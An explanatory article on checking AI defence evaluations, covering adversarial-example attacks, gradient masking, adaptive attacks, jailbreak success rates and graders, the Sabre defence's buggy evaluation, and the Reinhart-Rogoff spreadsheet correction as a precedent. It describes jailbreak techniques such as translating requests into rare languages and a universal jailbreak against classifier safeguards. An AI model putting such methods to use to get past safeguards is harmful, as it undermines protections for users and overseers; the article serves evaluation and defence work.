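# Re-running published code to audit AI defence evaluations, and the Reinhart-Rogoff precedent

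## What a defence evaluation measures and what checking it can mean

In AI security, a defence is a change to a model, or to the system around it, intended to protect against attack or misuse. For an image classifier, a program that sorts pictures into categories, the defence may be a filter that cleans up each picture before it is sorted. For a chatbot, it may be a second model that screens messages and replies for dangerous content. In a defence evaluation, researchers measure how well a defence works by attacking the defended system many times and counting how many attacks fail. The result is usually a single percentage, such as 95% of attacks blocked.

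The evaluation code that produces that percentage stores the test cases, runs the attack, calls the model, grades each outcome and averages the grades. An error in any part can shift the published figure, sometimes by a point or two and sometimes by nearly its whole value. People outside the original team can check the figure in several ways, which differ in what they can establish.

### From test cases to a published figure

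The simplest standard example uses MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits that a classifier has to sort into ten classes. Attackers look for adversarial examples, which are inputs altered so that the model misclassifies them although a person would still read the same digit. Carlini (2024), in *(yet another) Broken Adversarial Example Defense at IEEE S&P 2024*, describes the usual setup, in which the attacker may change each pixel's brightness by at most 0.3 on a scale from 0 (black) to 1 (white). The strongest papers claim about 95% accuracy under such attacks.

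Suppose the test set holds 1,000 digits. For each digit, the attack program searches, within the limit, for an altered version that the classifier misreads. The classifier then labels whatever version the search has produced. The grader is the rule, program or model that decides whether a test case counts as a success or a failure. Here it only has to compare two numerals, because every digit has a known correct label. If the classifier still reads 950 of the 1,000 digits correctly, the paper reports the average, 95%.

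A chatbot has no answer key of this kind. The research paper *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) describes how Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, tested a defence it had built from classifiers that screen a chatbot's inputs and outputs. The defence was tested against jailbreaks, which are prompts that get around a model's safeguards. The researchers began with ten questions about chemical weapons and disguised them with known jailbreaking tricks, ciphers, translations and rewordings. They discarded every prompt that failed even against a model with no safety training. From the rest, they set aside 5,681 attempts that used techniques absent from the classifiers' training.

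The grader in this case was a chain of language models. One decoded any cipher in the reply. Another compared the reply with a rubric, a list of key points the researchers had drawn from an unprotected model's answers. To count as a successful jailbreak, a reply had to cover at least a quarter of the topics in those answers and at least two distinct harmful ones. It also had to avoid being flagged as a refusal by a further model and pass a final check that it answered the original question. On average, the guarded system blocked 95% of attempts and the unguarded one blocked 14%.

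The one-quarter threshold was a choice, and in an earlier test with human attackers the same paper used a threshold of half the score of an unprotected answer. The set of test cases is not entirely clear either. A post on the company's website, also titled *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), reports the same result as a fall in successful jailbreaks from 86% to 4.4%, but it describes the test cases as 10,000 synthetic prompts, while the paper describes them as the held-out attempts. The discrepancy may well be harmless, but readers need the evaluation code to resolve it, which they could then do quickly.

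### What an attack success rate counts

Most chatbot evaluations report an attack success rate: the share of attempts, or of test cases, in which the attack achieves its aim. It makes a large difference which of the two an evaluation counts. Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026), in *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, set out a common version, in which the attacker gets up to K replies to each harmful request and the request counts as broken if the grader passes any one of them:

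attack success rate = (requests with at least one successful reply among K) ÷ (all requests)

If each try at a request has the same independent chance p of succeeding, the probability that at least one of K tries succeeds is 1 − (1 − p)^K. With p at 1%, the success rate against the same model is 1% with one try and about 60% with ninety.

The grader can matter even more. Nguyen and colleagues tested eight attacks on three models that anyone can download. One attack translated the harmful request into a language such as Zulu or Scots Gaelic. It succeeded in 144 of 150 cases (96.0%) when the grader only checked that the reply contained no stock refusal phrases, but in 4 of 150 (2.7%) when a language model judged whether the reply was a specific and convincing answer. For one of the three models, the researchers read a selected reply to each of the 50 requests and found that 31 only translated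 the request back into English. The phrase-matching grader counted these harmless replies as successful attacks, and a defence tested with it would have looked far worse than it was. *An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators* (2026) reports each grader's false positives separately because they directly raise the measured success rate.

Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, treat the grader as a stand-in, often a poor one, for the standard of harm that people care about. They add that two accurate rates may still not be comparable. They say that comparing a rate from single attempts with a rate from the best of many is like comparing two-year survival under a new drug with three-year survival under the old one.

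### Why an attack can only give an upper bound

For classifiers the usual figure is robust accuracy, loosely the share of inputs that the model still classifies correctly while under attack. The loose version leaves out which attack. The exact definition takes the worst case: for each input, consider every altered version within the allowed change, ask whether the model gets all of them right, and average the answers over the inputs. Write c(x′, y) = 1 if the model gives the altered input x′ its correct label y, and 0 if it does not. Then

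robust accuracy = average over inputs (x, y) of the minimum of c(x′, y), over all x′ within distance ε of x

where ε is the size of the allowed change, 0.3 in the MNIST example.

Researchers insist on measuring worst-case performance because an adversary chooses the input and will look for one that makes the system fail. Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019) point out in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* that a million random tests have less than a 0.1% chance of exposing a system that fails one time in a billion.

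The minimum usually can't be computed, because even a small image has far too many permitted alterations to try them all. An evaluation therefore runs a particular attack, which produces one altered version of each image, and reports the model's accuracy on those versions. The model can't do worse on that version of an image than on the worst permitted one, so the reported accuracy is an upper bound on the true robust accuracy on the same images.

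In the example with 1,000 digits, the attack found errors on 50, so the published robust accuracy is 95%. If misread versions also exist for 300 other digits and the search missed them, the true robust accuracy is 65%, but the program's output would look the same.

Uesato, O'Donoghue and colleagues formalised this argument in *Adversarial Risk and the Dangers of Evaluating Against Weak Attacks* (2018). They note that in ordinary machine learning, the error on a held-out test set is an unbiased estimate of future error, while an estimate of robustness from one attack is biased upward. They call the gap between estimated and true robustness the model's "obscurity" to that attack. A fault that weakens the attack, such as too few steps, a wrong setting or a broken line of code, therefore makes the defence look better. Such faults are also easy to miss, because a researcher who has just built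 a defence expects attacks on it to fail. Carlini and colleagues warn that attacks very often fail only because someone has applied them incorrectly.

The bound holds only if the attack stays within the allowed change and the grader is right. A bug that let the attack change pixel values by 0.4 instead of 0.3 could make a sound defence look bad, just as the phrase-matching grader did.

### Gradients, masking and adaptive attacks

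An attack can fail without any obvious sign because of how it searches. An MNIST classifier produces ten scores, one for each digit, and chooses the digit with the highest score. The attacker combines these scores into a single number, the loss, which rises as the classifier gets closer to an error. A neural network is a long chain of arithmetic, so calculus can show how fast the loss would change if any one pixel became slightly brighter. The gradient is the list of these rates for all the pixels.

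Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020), in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, describe the standard procedure. The attacker shifts every pixel a little in the direction that raises the loss, pulls back any pixel that has gone past the limit, computes the gradient afresh for the new image, and repeats this perhaps a thousand times. One step is

next x = Proj(x + α · sign(gradient of the loss at x))

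where α is the size of the step and Proj is the pulling back. It is much like climbing a hill in fog by the slope underfoot.

Gradient masking occurs when that slope is missing or misleading, so that a weak defence looks strong. Designers can cause it on purpose or by accident. According to Uesato and colleagues, a defence may remove the gradient, make it too small to use, or hide it with noise. Tramèr and colleagues examined one defence that keeps only the largest values in each layer of the network and sets the others to zero. The network's errors are still there, but tiny changes to the picture now make the output jump, so the gradient at any one point gives the attacker almost no help in finding them.

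One way to detect masking is to search without the gradient, by trying small random changes and measuring how the scores respond. Such a search uses less information, so it should do worse than one that uses the gradient. Carlini and colleagues count it as strong evidence of masking when it does better. Uesato and colleagues used this kind of search on several published defences. Accuracy under attack fell from 75% to 0% for a filter that removes noise from photographs, and from 75% to below 10% for PixelDefend. Adversarial training, which trains the classifier on attacked images, did much better, and they could report only that its true accuracy was below the original 47%.

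Results like these led researchers to demand adaptive attacks, which are designed for the specific defence under test. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018) adds that the attack should be built after the defence is complete and with full knowledge of how it works. It also recommends running several attacks and counting the defence as having failed on an image if any of them succeeds. If one attack breaks 100 of the 1,000 digits and another breaks a different 100, each alone suggests 90% robust accuracy, but together they show that it is at most 80%. Running more attacks can lower this upper bound but doesn't establish the exact value.

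The same logic applies in reverse to chatbots. If the grader is sound, the success rate of one attack is a lower bound on what a better attacker could achieve with the same number of tries. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) used adaptive attacks against 12 defences for language models, most of which had originally reported attack success rates near zero. The adaptive attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the defences.

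### Three kinds of check

A re-run executes the original code on the original data, both unchanged, to see whether it produces the published number. A reanalysis changes a line of code, an exclusion or a weight to see whether the number holds under other reasonable choices. Reading the original code or data for a reanalysis may also reveal plain mistakes. A fresh attack is a new attempt to defeat the defence without relying on the original authors' attack, and it provides evidence about whether the claim is true.

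The social sciences draw a similar distinction. The Center for Open Science (2025), in *Increasing Precision of Terms Related to Reproducibility and Replicability*, separates reproducibility (same data, same analysis) from robustness (same data, other justifiable analyses) and replicability (independent data). Robustness here is a property of a finding and is unrelated to robust accuracy. SCORE, a programme with 865 researchers, applied all three checks to published papers, and the centre reported the results in *Large-Scale Collaboration Releases New Findings on Research Credibility* (2026). Of 143 papers that the teams re-ran or reconstructed, 54% reproduced precisely. Independent analysts reanalysed 100 papers, and 34% of their reanalyses fell within a narrow range of the original result. With new data, 49% of 164 papers replicated. The measures were only weakly related, so passing one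 check is weak evidence that a paper would pass another.

Re-running a defence evaluation can reproduce a result that is far from the truth. If gradient masking has defeated the attack, the re-run repeats the failed attack and reports the same 95%. The University of Stirling's *Landmark study shows data sharing key to reproducibility* explains that a successful reproduction shows that the reported numbers match the underlying analysis, but doesn't test whether the measures are valid. A reanalysis is more likely to reveal the problem. For instance, doubling the number of attack steps should leave the success rate about the same, and if the rate rises, the original attack stopped too early. The distinction between reanalysis and a fresh attack is less clear when the changed code belongs to the attack, as it did when Carlini broke the Sabre defence in 2024 by altering one line of the original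 code.

A new attack can only lower the upper bound on a defence's robust accuracy, whereas replicating a psychology study with new data may move the result up or down. A claim of 95% robust accuracy is refuted if the attack breaks more than 5% of the test images within the allowed change. A failed attack shows only that the defence withstood that attack.

It also matters which claim is being checked. *What Did We Actually Measure?* (Batalis, 2026) suggests asking what each AI safety evaluation measured and which claims that measurement supports. Anthropic's 4.4% came from a fixed collection of prompts about ten questions. In February 2025 the company invited the public to attack a system with the same kind of defence, and within a week one team had found a universal jailbreak, a single strategy that drew detailed answers to all eight questions in the contest. A re-run might well reproduce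 the 4.4% exactly, since the jailbreak doesn't mean it was miscalculated, but the contest shows that the figure was a poor guide to how such a defence would fare against a determined attacker.

The case for examining code owes much to an episode in economics. In *Does high public debt consistently stifle economic growth?* (2013), Herndon, Ash and Pollin examined the working spreadsheet behind an influential 2010 paper on public debt by Carmen Reinhart and Kenneth Rogoff, who had sent it to them on request. The unaltered spreadsheet closely reproduced the published results. The three economists found the faults behind an average growth rate of −0.1% by reading and altering the spreadsheet, and recalculated the rate as 2.2%.

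People who audit AI defences can draw three different lessons from the Reinhart-Rogoff precedent. The first is that they should obtain the published evaluation code, rerun it and read it line by line. The second is that they should focus on attacking the defence afresh, since a result can be reproducible even if the original attack was weak. The third is that neither approach is enough without access inside the company, because the code, models and records needed to settle the question are often not public.

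## What the Reinhart-Rogoff correction found

### The 2010 claim and its use in policy

After the financial crisis of 2007–09, governments in Europe and North America owed far more than before, and economists wanted to know whether the debt would slow growth. In *Growth in a Time of Debt*, Reinhart and Rogoff (2010) studied this question using a new historical dataset and very simple arithmetic. They took 20 advanced economies from 1946 to 2009 and counted each year in each country as one observation, called a country-year. They sorted the country-years into four groups by the size of government debt relative to gross domestic product (GDP), the value of what a country produces in a year. Then they compared inflation-adjusted economic growth across the groups.

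Reinhart and Rogoff reported mean annual growth of 4.1% when debt was below 30% of GDP, 2.8% in both middle groups (30–60% and 60–90%) and −0.1% when debt exceeded 90%. Median growth fell less, from 2.9% in the 60–90% group to 1.6% above 90%. Their opening paragraph gave both results, saying that above 90% median growth was about one percentage point lower and mean growth several points lower. They saw "no obvious link" between debt and growth below 90%, so 90% looked like a threshold.

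Politicians who wanted to cut deficits soon began citing the paper. Herndon and colleagues point out that it was the only evidence on debt and growth in a budget plan by the Republican congressman Paul Ryan, which the US House of Representatives passed. The evidence was described in the plan as "conclusive". George Osborne, then the British finance minister, and Olli Rehn, then the European Commission's leading economic official, also cited the work often. Reinhart and Rogoff later objected that they had never advised Ryan and that President Obama's economic advisers had drawn on their research too.

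### From the public data to the working spreadsheet

The correction began as a term paper by Thomas Herndon, a doctoral student at the University of Massachusetts Amherst. His course, taught by Michael Ash and Robert Pollin, required each student to replicate a published economics paper. Reinhart and Rogoff had posted their historical data online by country, with careful notes on sources, but not the exact series, years and methods behind the averages in their 2010 paper. Herndon could not reproduce the −0.1% average from the posted data.

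Herndon and colleagues add that their first results from the public data were close to the ones they later presented as correct. At the time, though, Herndon had no way of telling whether the discrepancy came from his own work or from the published paper. He asked Reinhart and Rogoff three times for full documentation, according to Pollin (2014), in *Response to Charges Concerning the Herndon/Ash/Pollin Replication*. The economist Dean Baker had already emailed Reinhart for the data in 2010 and received no answer. Rogoff confirms this in a 2015 addendum to *FAQ on Herndon, Ash and Pollin's Critique* (2013) and attributes her silence to the email's insulting tone.

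On 4 April 2013 Reinhart sent Herndon the working spreadsheet. She told him to publish whatever results he had and said she would not have time to discuss them. The three critics posted their paper on 15 April.

The unmodified spreadsheet gave averages of 4.1%, 2.9%, 3.4% and −0.1% for the four groups. An appendix table by Reinhart and Rogoff lists 4.1%, 2.8%, 2.8% and −0.1%. The only sizeable mismatch is in the 60–90% group, where the bar chart in the 2010 paper matches the spreadsheet rather than the appendix. Someone who only re-ran the calculation would have questioned the 60–90% figure and confirmed the famous −0.1%.

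### The four faults

The best-known error is in the spreadsheet formulas for the averages. The summary sheet had one row for each of the 20 countries, from row 30 to row 49, but the formulas covered only rows 30 to 44 and so left out Australia, Austria, Belgium, Canada and Denmark. Austria and Denmark never had debt above 90% of GDP in the period, so the group above 90% lost three of its ten countries. Belgium was the largest loss, with 25 country-years. Reinhart and Rogoff evidently thought Belgium was included, since they name it as a source of recent high-debt observations and report 96 country-years above 90%, although the formula averaged only 71.

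The same mistake affected a second table in the 2010 paper, with data going back to 1790, and readers could have caught it there with a calculator. The table lists each country's growth, with the average underneath. Fourteen countries have a figure for debt above 90%, and those figures average 2.0%. The printed average is 1.7%, which is the average without Australia, Belgium and Canada. The paper included no such list for the −0.1% figure, so readers could check it only in the spreadsheet.

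Separately, Reinhart and Rogoff left Australia and Canada in 1946–50 and New Zealand in 1946–49 out of the post-war calculation, although the spreadsheet contained growth and debt figures for those years. All 14 country-years belonged in the highest-debt group, and they were the only years that did for Australia and Canada. New Zealand's economy grew by 7.7%, 11.9%, −9.9% and 10.8% in its four missing years. Without them, the country's only year in the group was 1951, when its economy shrank by 7.6%.

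The United States remained in the averages for 1946–49, when its economy contracted in three years out of four as the country demobilised. The paper notes that high growth with high debt clusters in the years after the Second World War, and gives Australia and New Zealand as examples of countries that did well, but does not mention that some of those years are missing from the post-war averages.

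The dispute over weights concerns how to average the remaining data. Reinhart and Rogoff first averaged each country's growth over all its years in a group, and then averaged the country figures. The critics averaged all the country-years directly. If a country *c* spends n years in the group and grows by m on average over those years, the two methods are

equal weight per country = (sum of m over the countries) ÷ (number of countries)

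equal weight per country-year = (sum of n × m over the countries) ÷ (sum of n over the countries)

Britain's public debt was above 90% of GDP for 19 years, and its growth in those years averaged 2.4%. The first method gives all 19 years together the same weight as the single year 1951 in New Zealand.

Finally, there was a copying slip. New Zealand's own sheet had −7.6% for 1951 and the summary sheet had −7.9%.

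### Working through the average

The critics' country figures for debt above 90% are enough to rebuild every version of the average by hand.

| Country | Years above 90% | Mean growth, all years (%) | Mean growth in the 2010 calculation (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Australia | 5 | 3.8 | left out |
| Belgium | 25 | 2.6 | left out |
| Canada | 5 | 3.0 | left out |
| Greece | 19 | 2.9 | 2.9 |
| Ireland | 7 | 2.4 | 2.4 |
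| Italy | 10 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Japan | 11 | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| New Zealand | 5 | 2.6 | −7.9 |
| United Kingdom | 19 | 2.4 | 2.4 |
| United States | 4 | −2.0 | −2.0 |

The 2010 calculation averages the seven countries in the last column:

(2.9 + 2.4 + 1.0 + 0.7 − 7.9 + 2.4 − 2.0) ÷ 7 = −0.5 ÷ 7 ≈ −0.1

The six countries other than New Zealand average 1.2%. One bad year in a small economy accounts for the minus sign.

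Using all the data with Reinhart and Rogoff's equal weights gives a mean of 1.9%, since the ten figures in the third column add up to 19.4. Weighting by country-years instead means multiplying each figure by its number of years. The products add up to about 239, and dividing by 110 country-years gives 2.2%.

With complete data, the choice between the two weightings changes the result by only 0.3 percentage points. The −0.1% figure does not hold even if Reinhart and Rogoff were right to weight by country.

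### How the faults combine

Herndon and colleagues also recalculated the average with every combination of the three main faults.

| Data used | Equal weight per country-year (%) | Equal weight per country (%) |
|---|---|---|
| All data | 2.2 | 1.9 |
| Formula stops at line 44 | 1.9 | 1.4 |
| Early post-war years missing | 1.9 | 0.3 |
| Both | 1.7 | 0.0 |

The copying slip takes the last figure from 0.0% to −0.1%.

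The formula error, which made the case famous, alone lowers the correct average from 2.2% to 1.9%. It lowers the average by 0.2 points if the early years are also missing, by 0.5 if the countries have equal weights, and by 0.3 if both are true. The error was not decisive, because with all 20 lines in the formula, Belgium would have joined the seven countries and the average would have been 0.3%, which still looks like a collapse in growth. Australia and Canada would have stayed out because the exclusions had removed all their high-debt years.

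Most of the error came from combining the missing years with equal weights for each country. Together, they made a single year of −7.6% growth, 1951, represent New Zealand and count for an eighth of the average, or a seventh once the formula error had removed Belgium. If the average is weighted by country-years instead, that year is one of 96 observations and hardly matters. With all its data included, New Zealand contributes 2.6% even under equal weights, which doesn't distort the average.

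The faults interact, so it is hard to say how much each contributed. Adding any one of the three main faults to the correct calculation lowers average growth by 0.3 points, which would make 0.9 in total, but adding all three lowers it by 2.2. Rogoff maintains that most of the difference came from the weighting. That is true if the weights are changed first, since country-year weights raise the faulty average from 0.0% to 1.7%. But if the missing years are restored first, the average rises to 1.4%, and changing the weights then adds only half a point. Pollin accepts that none of the three problems is large by itself, and that there would have been nothing of substance to discuss if the formula error had been the only one.

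An auditor who had found the formula error, corrected it and stopped would have found a real mistake and left the conclusion standing.

### What Reinhart and Rogoff conceded and what they denied

Reinhart and Rogoff acknowledged the formula error online on the night they received the critique. Ten days later, in *Reinhart and Rogoff: Responding to Our Critics* (2013), they "adamantly" denied the other two charges, selective exclusion and unconventional weighting.

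Reinhart and Rogoff's best argument concerned the medians. Their 2010 work gave four estimates of growth when debt exceeded 90% of GDP, the mean and median for the post-war years and the mean and median for the long sample. Three were between 1.6% and 1.9%, not far from the critics' 2.2%. The April critique discussed only the fourth, −0.1%. Reinhart and Rogoff said they had always used the median in public, because extreme values distort it less, and had spoken of a drop in growth of about one percentage point. Their 2012 paper with Vincent Reinhart also put average growth above the 90% debt threshold at 2.3%. They had therefore moved away from the −0.1% before anyone criticised it, although they had not withdrawn it.

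The April critique arguably left out too much, and Herndon and colleagues filled the gap in the version a journal published that December. They found that the median had the same faults as the mean, and recalculated the post-war median above 90% as 2.3% rather than 1.6%, against 2.9% for the group just below. They also changed their description of the weighting from "unconventional" to "inappropriate".

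Reinhart and Rogoff had support for the weighting itself. They quoted James Hamilton, a time-series specialist, who thought it "quite unjustified" to see a deep flaw in their method or an obvious advantage in the alternative. Rogoff says equal weights stop any one country's peculiarities from dominating and allow for serial correlation, the tendency of neighbouring years in the same country to resemble each other.

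The serial-correlation argument is serious, as the critics conceded in their first draft. Britain's 19 years are not independent observations. If half of any year's departure from normal growth carried over into the next, the 19 years would, by a standard formula, provide about as much information as seven independent ones. Britain would then deserve more weight than New Zealand, which has a single year, but far less than 19 times as much. The more growth depends on lasting features of a country, the closer to equal the countries' weights should be. Neither side worked out what the weights should be, and Reinhart and Rogoff had not explained their choice in the original paper.

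Rogoff's first reason is less convincing here. Equal weights stop Belgium's 25 years from dominating the result, but they also gave New Zealand's worst year a seventh of the total weight, which is the sort of peculiarity he wanted to guard against.

Reinhart and Rogoff's replies on the missing years are weaker. They said archival research requires constant judgement, and Rogoff writes that they left out post-war observations where they still had doubts about the data. They pointed out that they had also dropped Spanish growth for 1959–80 because their sources disagreed, which hurt their own case because Spain had little debt and grew fast in those years. This is decent evidence that they didn't pick exclusions to suit their conclusion. They added that the long sample had included all the available years for New Zealand. But they never explained why they kept the years 1946–49 for the United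 States and left them out for Australia and Canada.

Reinhart and Rogoff's result doesn't hold even if the aftermath of the war is left out for every country. They argue for leaving it out because a country recovering from a war differs from one that runs up debt in peacetime. Australia, Canada, New Zealand and the United States had debt above 90% of GDP only between 1946 and 1951. Leaving out all four gives average growth of 2.0% for the other six countries, compared with 1.9% for all ten.

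On 5 May, Reinhart and Rogoff (2013) published a formal correction, *Errata*. They extended the formula to all 20 countries, which raised mean post-war growth at debt above 90% of GDP to 0.3% and the median to 1.9%. They then added New Zealand's figures for 1948 and 1949, which they described as a "coding correction", and replaced the country's growth series. Their original source placed a boom and bust in 1950–51, while New Zealand's historical statistics put the boom in 1951, with growth of about 14% or more, and the bust in 1952. Official GDP figures begin only in 1955, so it is unclear which dating is right.

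With the replacement series, mean growth at debt above 90% of GDP was 2.0%, compared with 1.0% with the original series. The median was 2.5%, compared with 1.9%. Median growth just below the 90% threshold was 2.9%, so the replacement series gave a drop of 0.4 points across the threshold, where the 2010 figures had shown 1.3. With countries weighted equally, using a different source for a few years in one small country changed the mean by a full point.

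The correction does not seem to have restored all the missing data. Averaging eight countries from the critics' figures gives the 1.0% if Australia and Canada are left out and New Zealand is represented only by 1948, 1949 and 1951. New Zealand's growth in those three years averages −2.2%, and the other seven countries' growth rates add up to 10.0, so the total is 7.8, which divided by 8 rounds to 1.0. If this reconstruction is right, the correction still omitted the early Australian and Canadian years, along with New Zealand's two good years, 1946 and 1947.

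### Is there a threshold at 90%?

The corrections disposed of the −0.1%. They did not settle whether growth weakens at high debt, or whether 90% is a special point.

On the corrected figures, growth is still lower when debt is above 90% of GDP, at 2.2% against 3.2% in the group just below. Herndon and colleagues split the top group to look for a sudden drop and found a gradual decline, with growth averaging 2.4% for debt between 90% and 120% of GDP and 1.6% above that. The steepest fall they found was at low debt, from almost 5% with no debt to slightly more than 3% with debt at 30% of GDP. The pattern also varied by period. From 2000 to 2009, growth averaged 1.7% above the 90% threshold and 1.3% in the group just below, although the 1.7% figure is based on only 31 country-years from four countries.

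Reinhart and Rogoff replied that they had never meant that growth drops suddenly at 90%. In an August 2010 article they had compared the 90% line to a speed limit of 55 miles an hour. A speed limit has to be set at some figure, but the risk of a crash does not jump between 54 and 56, and they likewise expected no sudden change in growth between debt of 89% and 91%. In their errata they added a table for 1955–2012, which leaves out the immediate post-war years. In that table, average growth declines steadily as debt rises across the four groups, from 4.5% to 3.1%, 2.2% and 1.4%. This supports their broader claim that high debt and slow growth go together, and it shows no special break at 90%.

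High debt can accompany slow growth without causing it. A recession, for example, cuts tax revenue and shrinks GDP, which raises the debt ratio. Heimberger (2023), in *Do higher public debt levels reduce economic growth?*, combined 816 estimates from 47 studies. On a simple average, growth was 0.14 percentage points lower for each extra 10 percentage points of debt relative to GDP. After he corrected for publication bias, the tendency of journals and authors to favour striking results, he could no longer rule out an effect of zero. Studies that adjusted for reverse causation also tended to find less harm.

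An earlier working-paper version by Heimberger (2021), under the same title, describes one such study. Ugo Panizza and Andrea Presbitero used the fact that exchange-rate shifts change the size of a government's foreign-currency debt. This gave them changes in debt that slow growth had not caused in the ordinary way, and when they relied on those changes, the link between debt and growth disappeared.

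Economists who have searched for thresholds disagree. Heimberger's survey lists several studies that found one at or near 90% and others that found none common to all countries. His own analysis found no uniform threshold, and estimates varied with the data and the statistical method. An OECD paper, *Public debt, economic growth and nonlinear effects*, applied formal tests to a variant of the Reinhart-Rogoff dataset. It reports some evidence that growth falls at higher debt, but the result was very sensitive to the choice of years and countries.

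*Public Debt and Economic Growth* (Salmon, 2025) reviews 70 studies and is much more favourable to Reinhart and Rogoff. The Mercatus Center, a policy institute, published the review, which argues for lower public debt. Of the 48 studies that looked for a tipping point, 42 found one, and the average for advanced economies was 75–80% of GDP. Salmon's central estimate is that growth falls by 0.13 points for each 10 points of debt, nearly the same as Heimberger's simple average.

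The two reviewers almost entirely agree on what the published studies report, but they differ on how far to trust it. A count of 42 out of 48 is impressive only if studies that found no threshold were as likely to be published, and an average of 75–80% can hide large differences between countries.

The most recent work suggests that the debt threshold varies by country. *Explaining cross-country heterogeneity in debt overhang thresholds*, a policy brief by Bhattacharya, Goumilevski and colleagues based on a 2026 International Monetary Fund working paper, estimates a separate threshold for each of 105 countries. Among high-income countries, the thresholds ran from about 33% of GDP to over 200%. Countries with stronger institutions, a good record of repayment and larger domestic financial sectors tended to have higher thresholds. The economists do not claim to have shown that these factors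 raise the threshold, but they conclude that governments should judge debt risks country by country instead of by a uniform benchmark.

The 2013 correction overturned the claim that growth in advanced economies averages about zero once debt passes 90% of GDP. The modest negative association between debt and growth that Reinhart and Rogoff also reported remains in the corrected data, and economists still disagree about how much of it is the effect of debt.

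## An AI defence whose evaluation failed on single lines of code

The closest parallel in AI security came eleven years after the spreadsheet. *Sabre* (Diallo and Patras, 2024) presented a defence that uses spectral filtering to clean up an input before it reaches a classifier. Spectral filtering generally means splitting a picture or a sound into broad and fine patterns and suppressing those that look like noise. The IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy (IEEE S&P), one of the top computer security conferences, accepted the paper for its 2024 meeting.

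Nicholas Carlini had by then broken more than 30 published defences. In *Cutting through buggy adversarial example defenses* (2024), he traced Sabre's apparent strength to a bug in the evaluation code that had severely weakened the attack. When he fixed one line, robust accuracy fell to 0%. Sabre's authors responded by changing the code three times, and each version had a new bug that weakened the attack. Carlini wrote that bugs are acceptable, especially when researchers have tidied up their code for release, but he criticised the authors' response and the reviewers for missing results that could not be right.

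### Results that could not be right

A reader could have found the problem without opening the code. One graph in the Sabre paper plots accuracy on MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits, against how much the attacker may change each pixel. As Carlini points out, the graph shows accuracy of over 60% for a change of 0.5. No classifier can do better than about 10% against changes that large.

The proof needs only one picture. Brightness runs from 0 to 1, so every pixel of every image lies within 0.5 of middle grey. An attacker with a limit of 0.5 can therefore turn any digit into a solid grey square. All the test images are now identical, and the classifier has to give them all the same answer. If it answers "seven", it is right about the sevens and wrong about everything else. In the notation used earlier for robust accuracy,

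robust accuracy at 0.5 ≤ average of c(grey, y) ≤ share of the most common digit

If the ten digits are equally common, accuracy can be at most 10%. The standard MNIST test set has slightly more ones than any other digit, 1,135 out of 10,000 images, so the maximum there is 11.35%. Random guessing does no better on average, and a stronger attack than the grey square can only lower accuracy.

The other sign was in the results for Speech Commands, a collection of short recordings of spoken words. Diallo and Patras reported 83% accuracy without an attack and 94% under attack, which would mean that the attack reduced the classifier's errors by nearly two-thirds. Robust accuracy, measured on the worst permitted version of each recording, can't exceed ordinary accuracy, because an attacker can always leave a recording unchanged.

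The authors replied that Sabre removes noise from its inputs, which makes them easier to classify. Carlini answered that, if so, the function attack(x) = x, which returns the input unchanged, would be a stronger attack than the ones in the paper. Removing noise may well help a classifier, but Carlini's answer seems decisive because an attack that does worse than no attack has not come close to finding the worst case.

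Researchers had known about such checks for years. Carlini and colleagues included the grey image in their 2019 checklist, along with several others:

- A larger permitted change should never make an attack less successful.
- An attack that takes many small steps should beat one that takes a single step.
- An attacker who can see inside the model should do at least as well as one who can't.
- An attacker with no limit at all should always succeed, if only by swapping in a picture of something else.

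The reasoning behind each check is much the same. One attacker has every option the other has and more, so if it does worse, its search went wrong. The checks don't reveal the cause, and an evaluation can pass them all and still be badly wrong. An attack that breaks 5% of images where a better one would break 60% can still break steadily more as the limit rises.

A similar paper had appeared at IEEE S&P the year before, in 2023. According to Carlini, it reported an attack success rate of about 30% when each pixel could change by 2.5, although pixel values only range from 0 to 1. A limit of 1.0 already lets an attacker replace any image with any other. The paper also claimed robustness against an attacker who could overwrite the central 90% of an image, which contains almost all of an MNIST digit.

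The checks still catch errors. *ReACT-CLIP* (Malik, Aremu and colleagues, 2026) studied defences for CLIP, a model that matches pictures with written descriptions. In some newer evaluations, accuracy was higher under attack than on clean images. This pointed to label leakage, meaning that information about the correct answer had reached the defence during the test.

Their own defence would benefit from the same scrutiny. Its accuracy stays at about 60% as the permitted change grows from 1/255 to 16/255, although a larger change should help the attacker. In their basic setup, the attack program uses only the undefended model. The steady accuracy may therefore be due as much to a weak attack as to a strong defence.

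### A wrapper that hid the gradient

The impossible results showed that something had gone wrong with the attack on Sabre. Carlini had to read the code to find out what. The four versions failed in different ways:

| Version of the code | Fault | Carlini's change | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| First release | A wrapper replaced the filter's true gradient with a wrong one | Removed the wrapper | 0% robust accuracy |
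| Second | A new rounding step reversed the gradient | Put a wrapper around the rounding | 21% attack success on MNIST, against 13% reported for rounding alone |
| Third | Rounding set the gradient to zero | Switched off one line during the attack | Robust accuracy fell from 90% to 0% |
| Fourth | The attack stepped in the wrong direction | Reversed the step | 4% robust accuracy |

The wrapper in the first release came from a technique called backward pass differentiable approximation, or BPDA, which Carlini had helped to invent. Some defences process an image in a way that leaves the attacker without a usable gradient. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* explains that an attacker can get round this if the processed image stays close to the original. The attack program runs the processing step as normal when it computes the classifier's answer, but treats the step as if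 it left the image unchanged when it computes the gradient. The resulting gradient is slightly wrong, but it is usually good enough over many iterations of the attack.

In symbols, write g for the processing step and f for the loss computed from its output. For a single pixel, the chain rule of calculus gives

true slope = f′(g(x)) × g′(x)

and the wrapper replaces g′(x) with 1.

Sabre's filter already had a usable gradient, which the wrapper replaced with a poor guess. A toy example shows how much harm this can do. Suppose a filter replaces each of two neighbouring pixels with their average, and the loss rises by 3 for each unit of brightness in the first filtered pixel and falls by 1 for each unit in the second. Brightening either original pixel by one unit raises both filtered pixels by half a unit, so the true slope is (3 − 1) ÷ 2 = 1 for each original pixel, and the attacker should brighten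 both.

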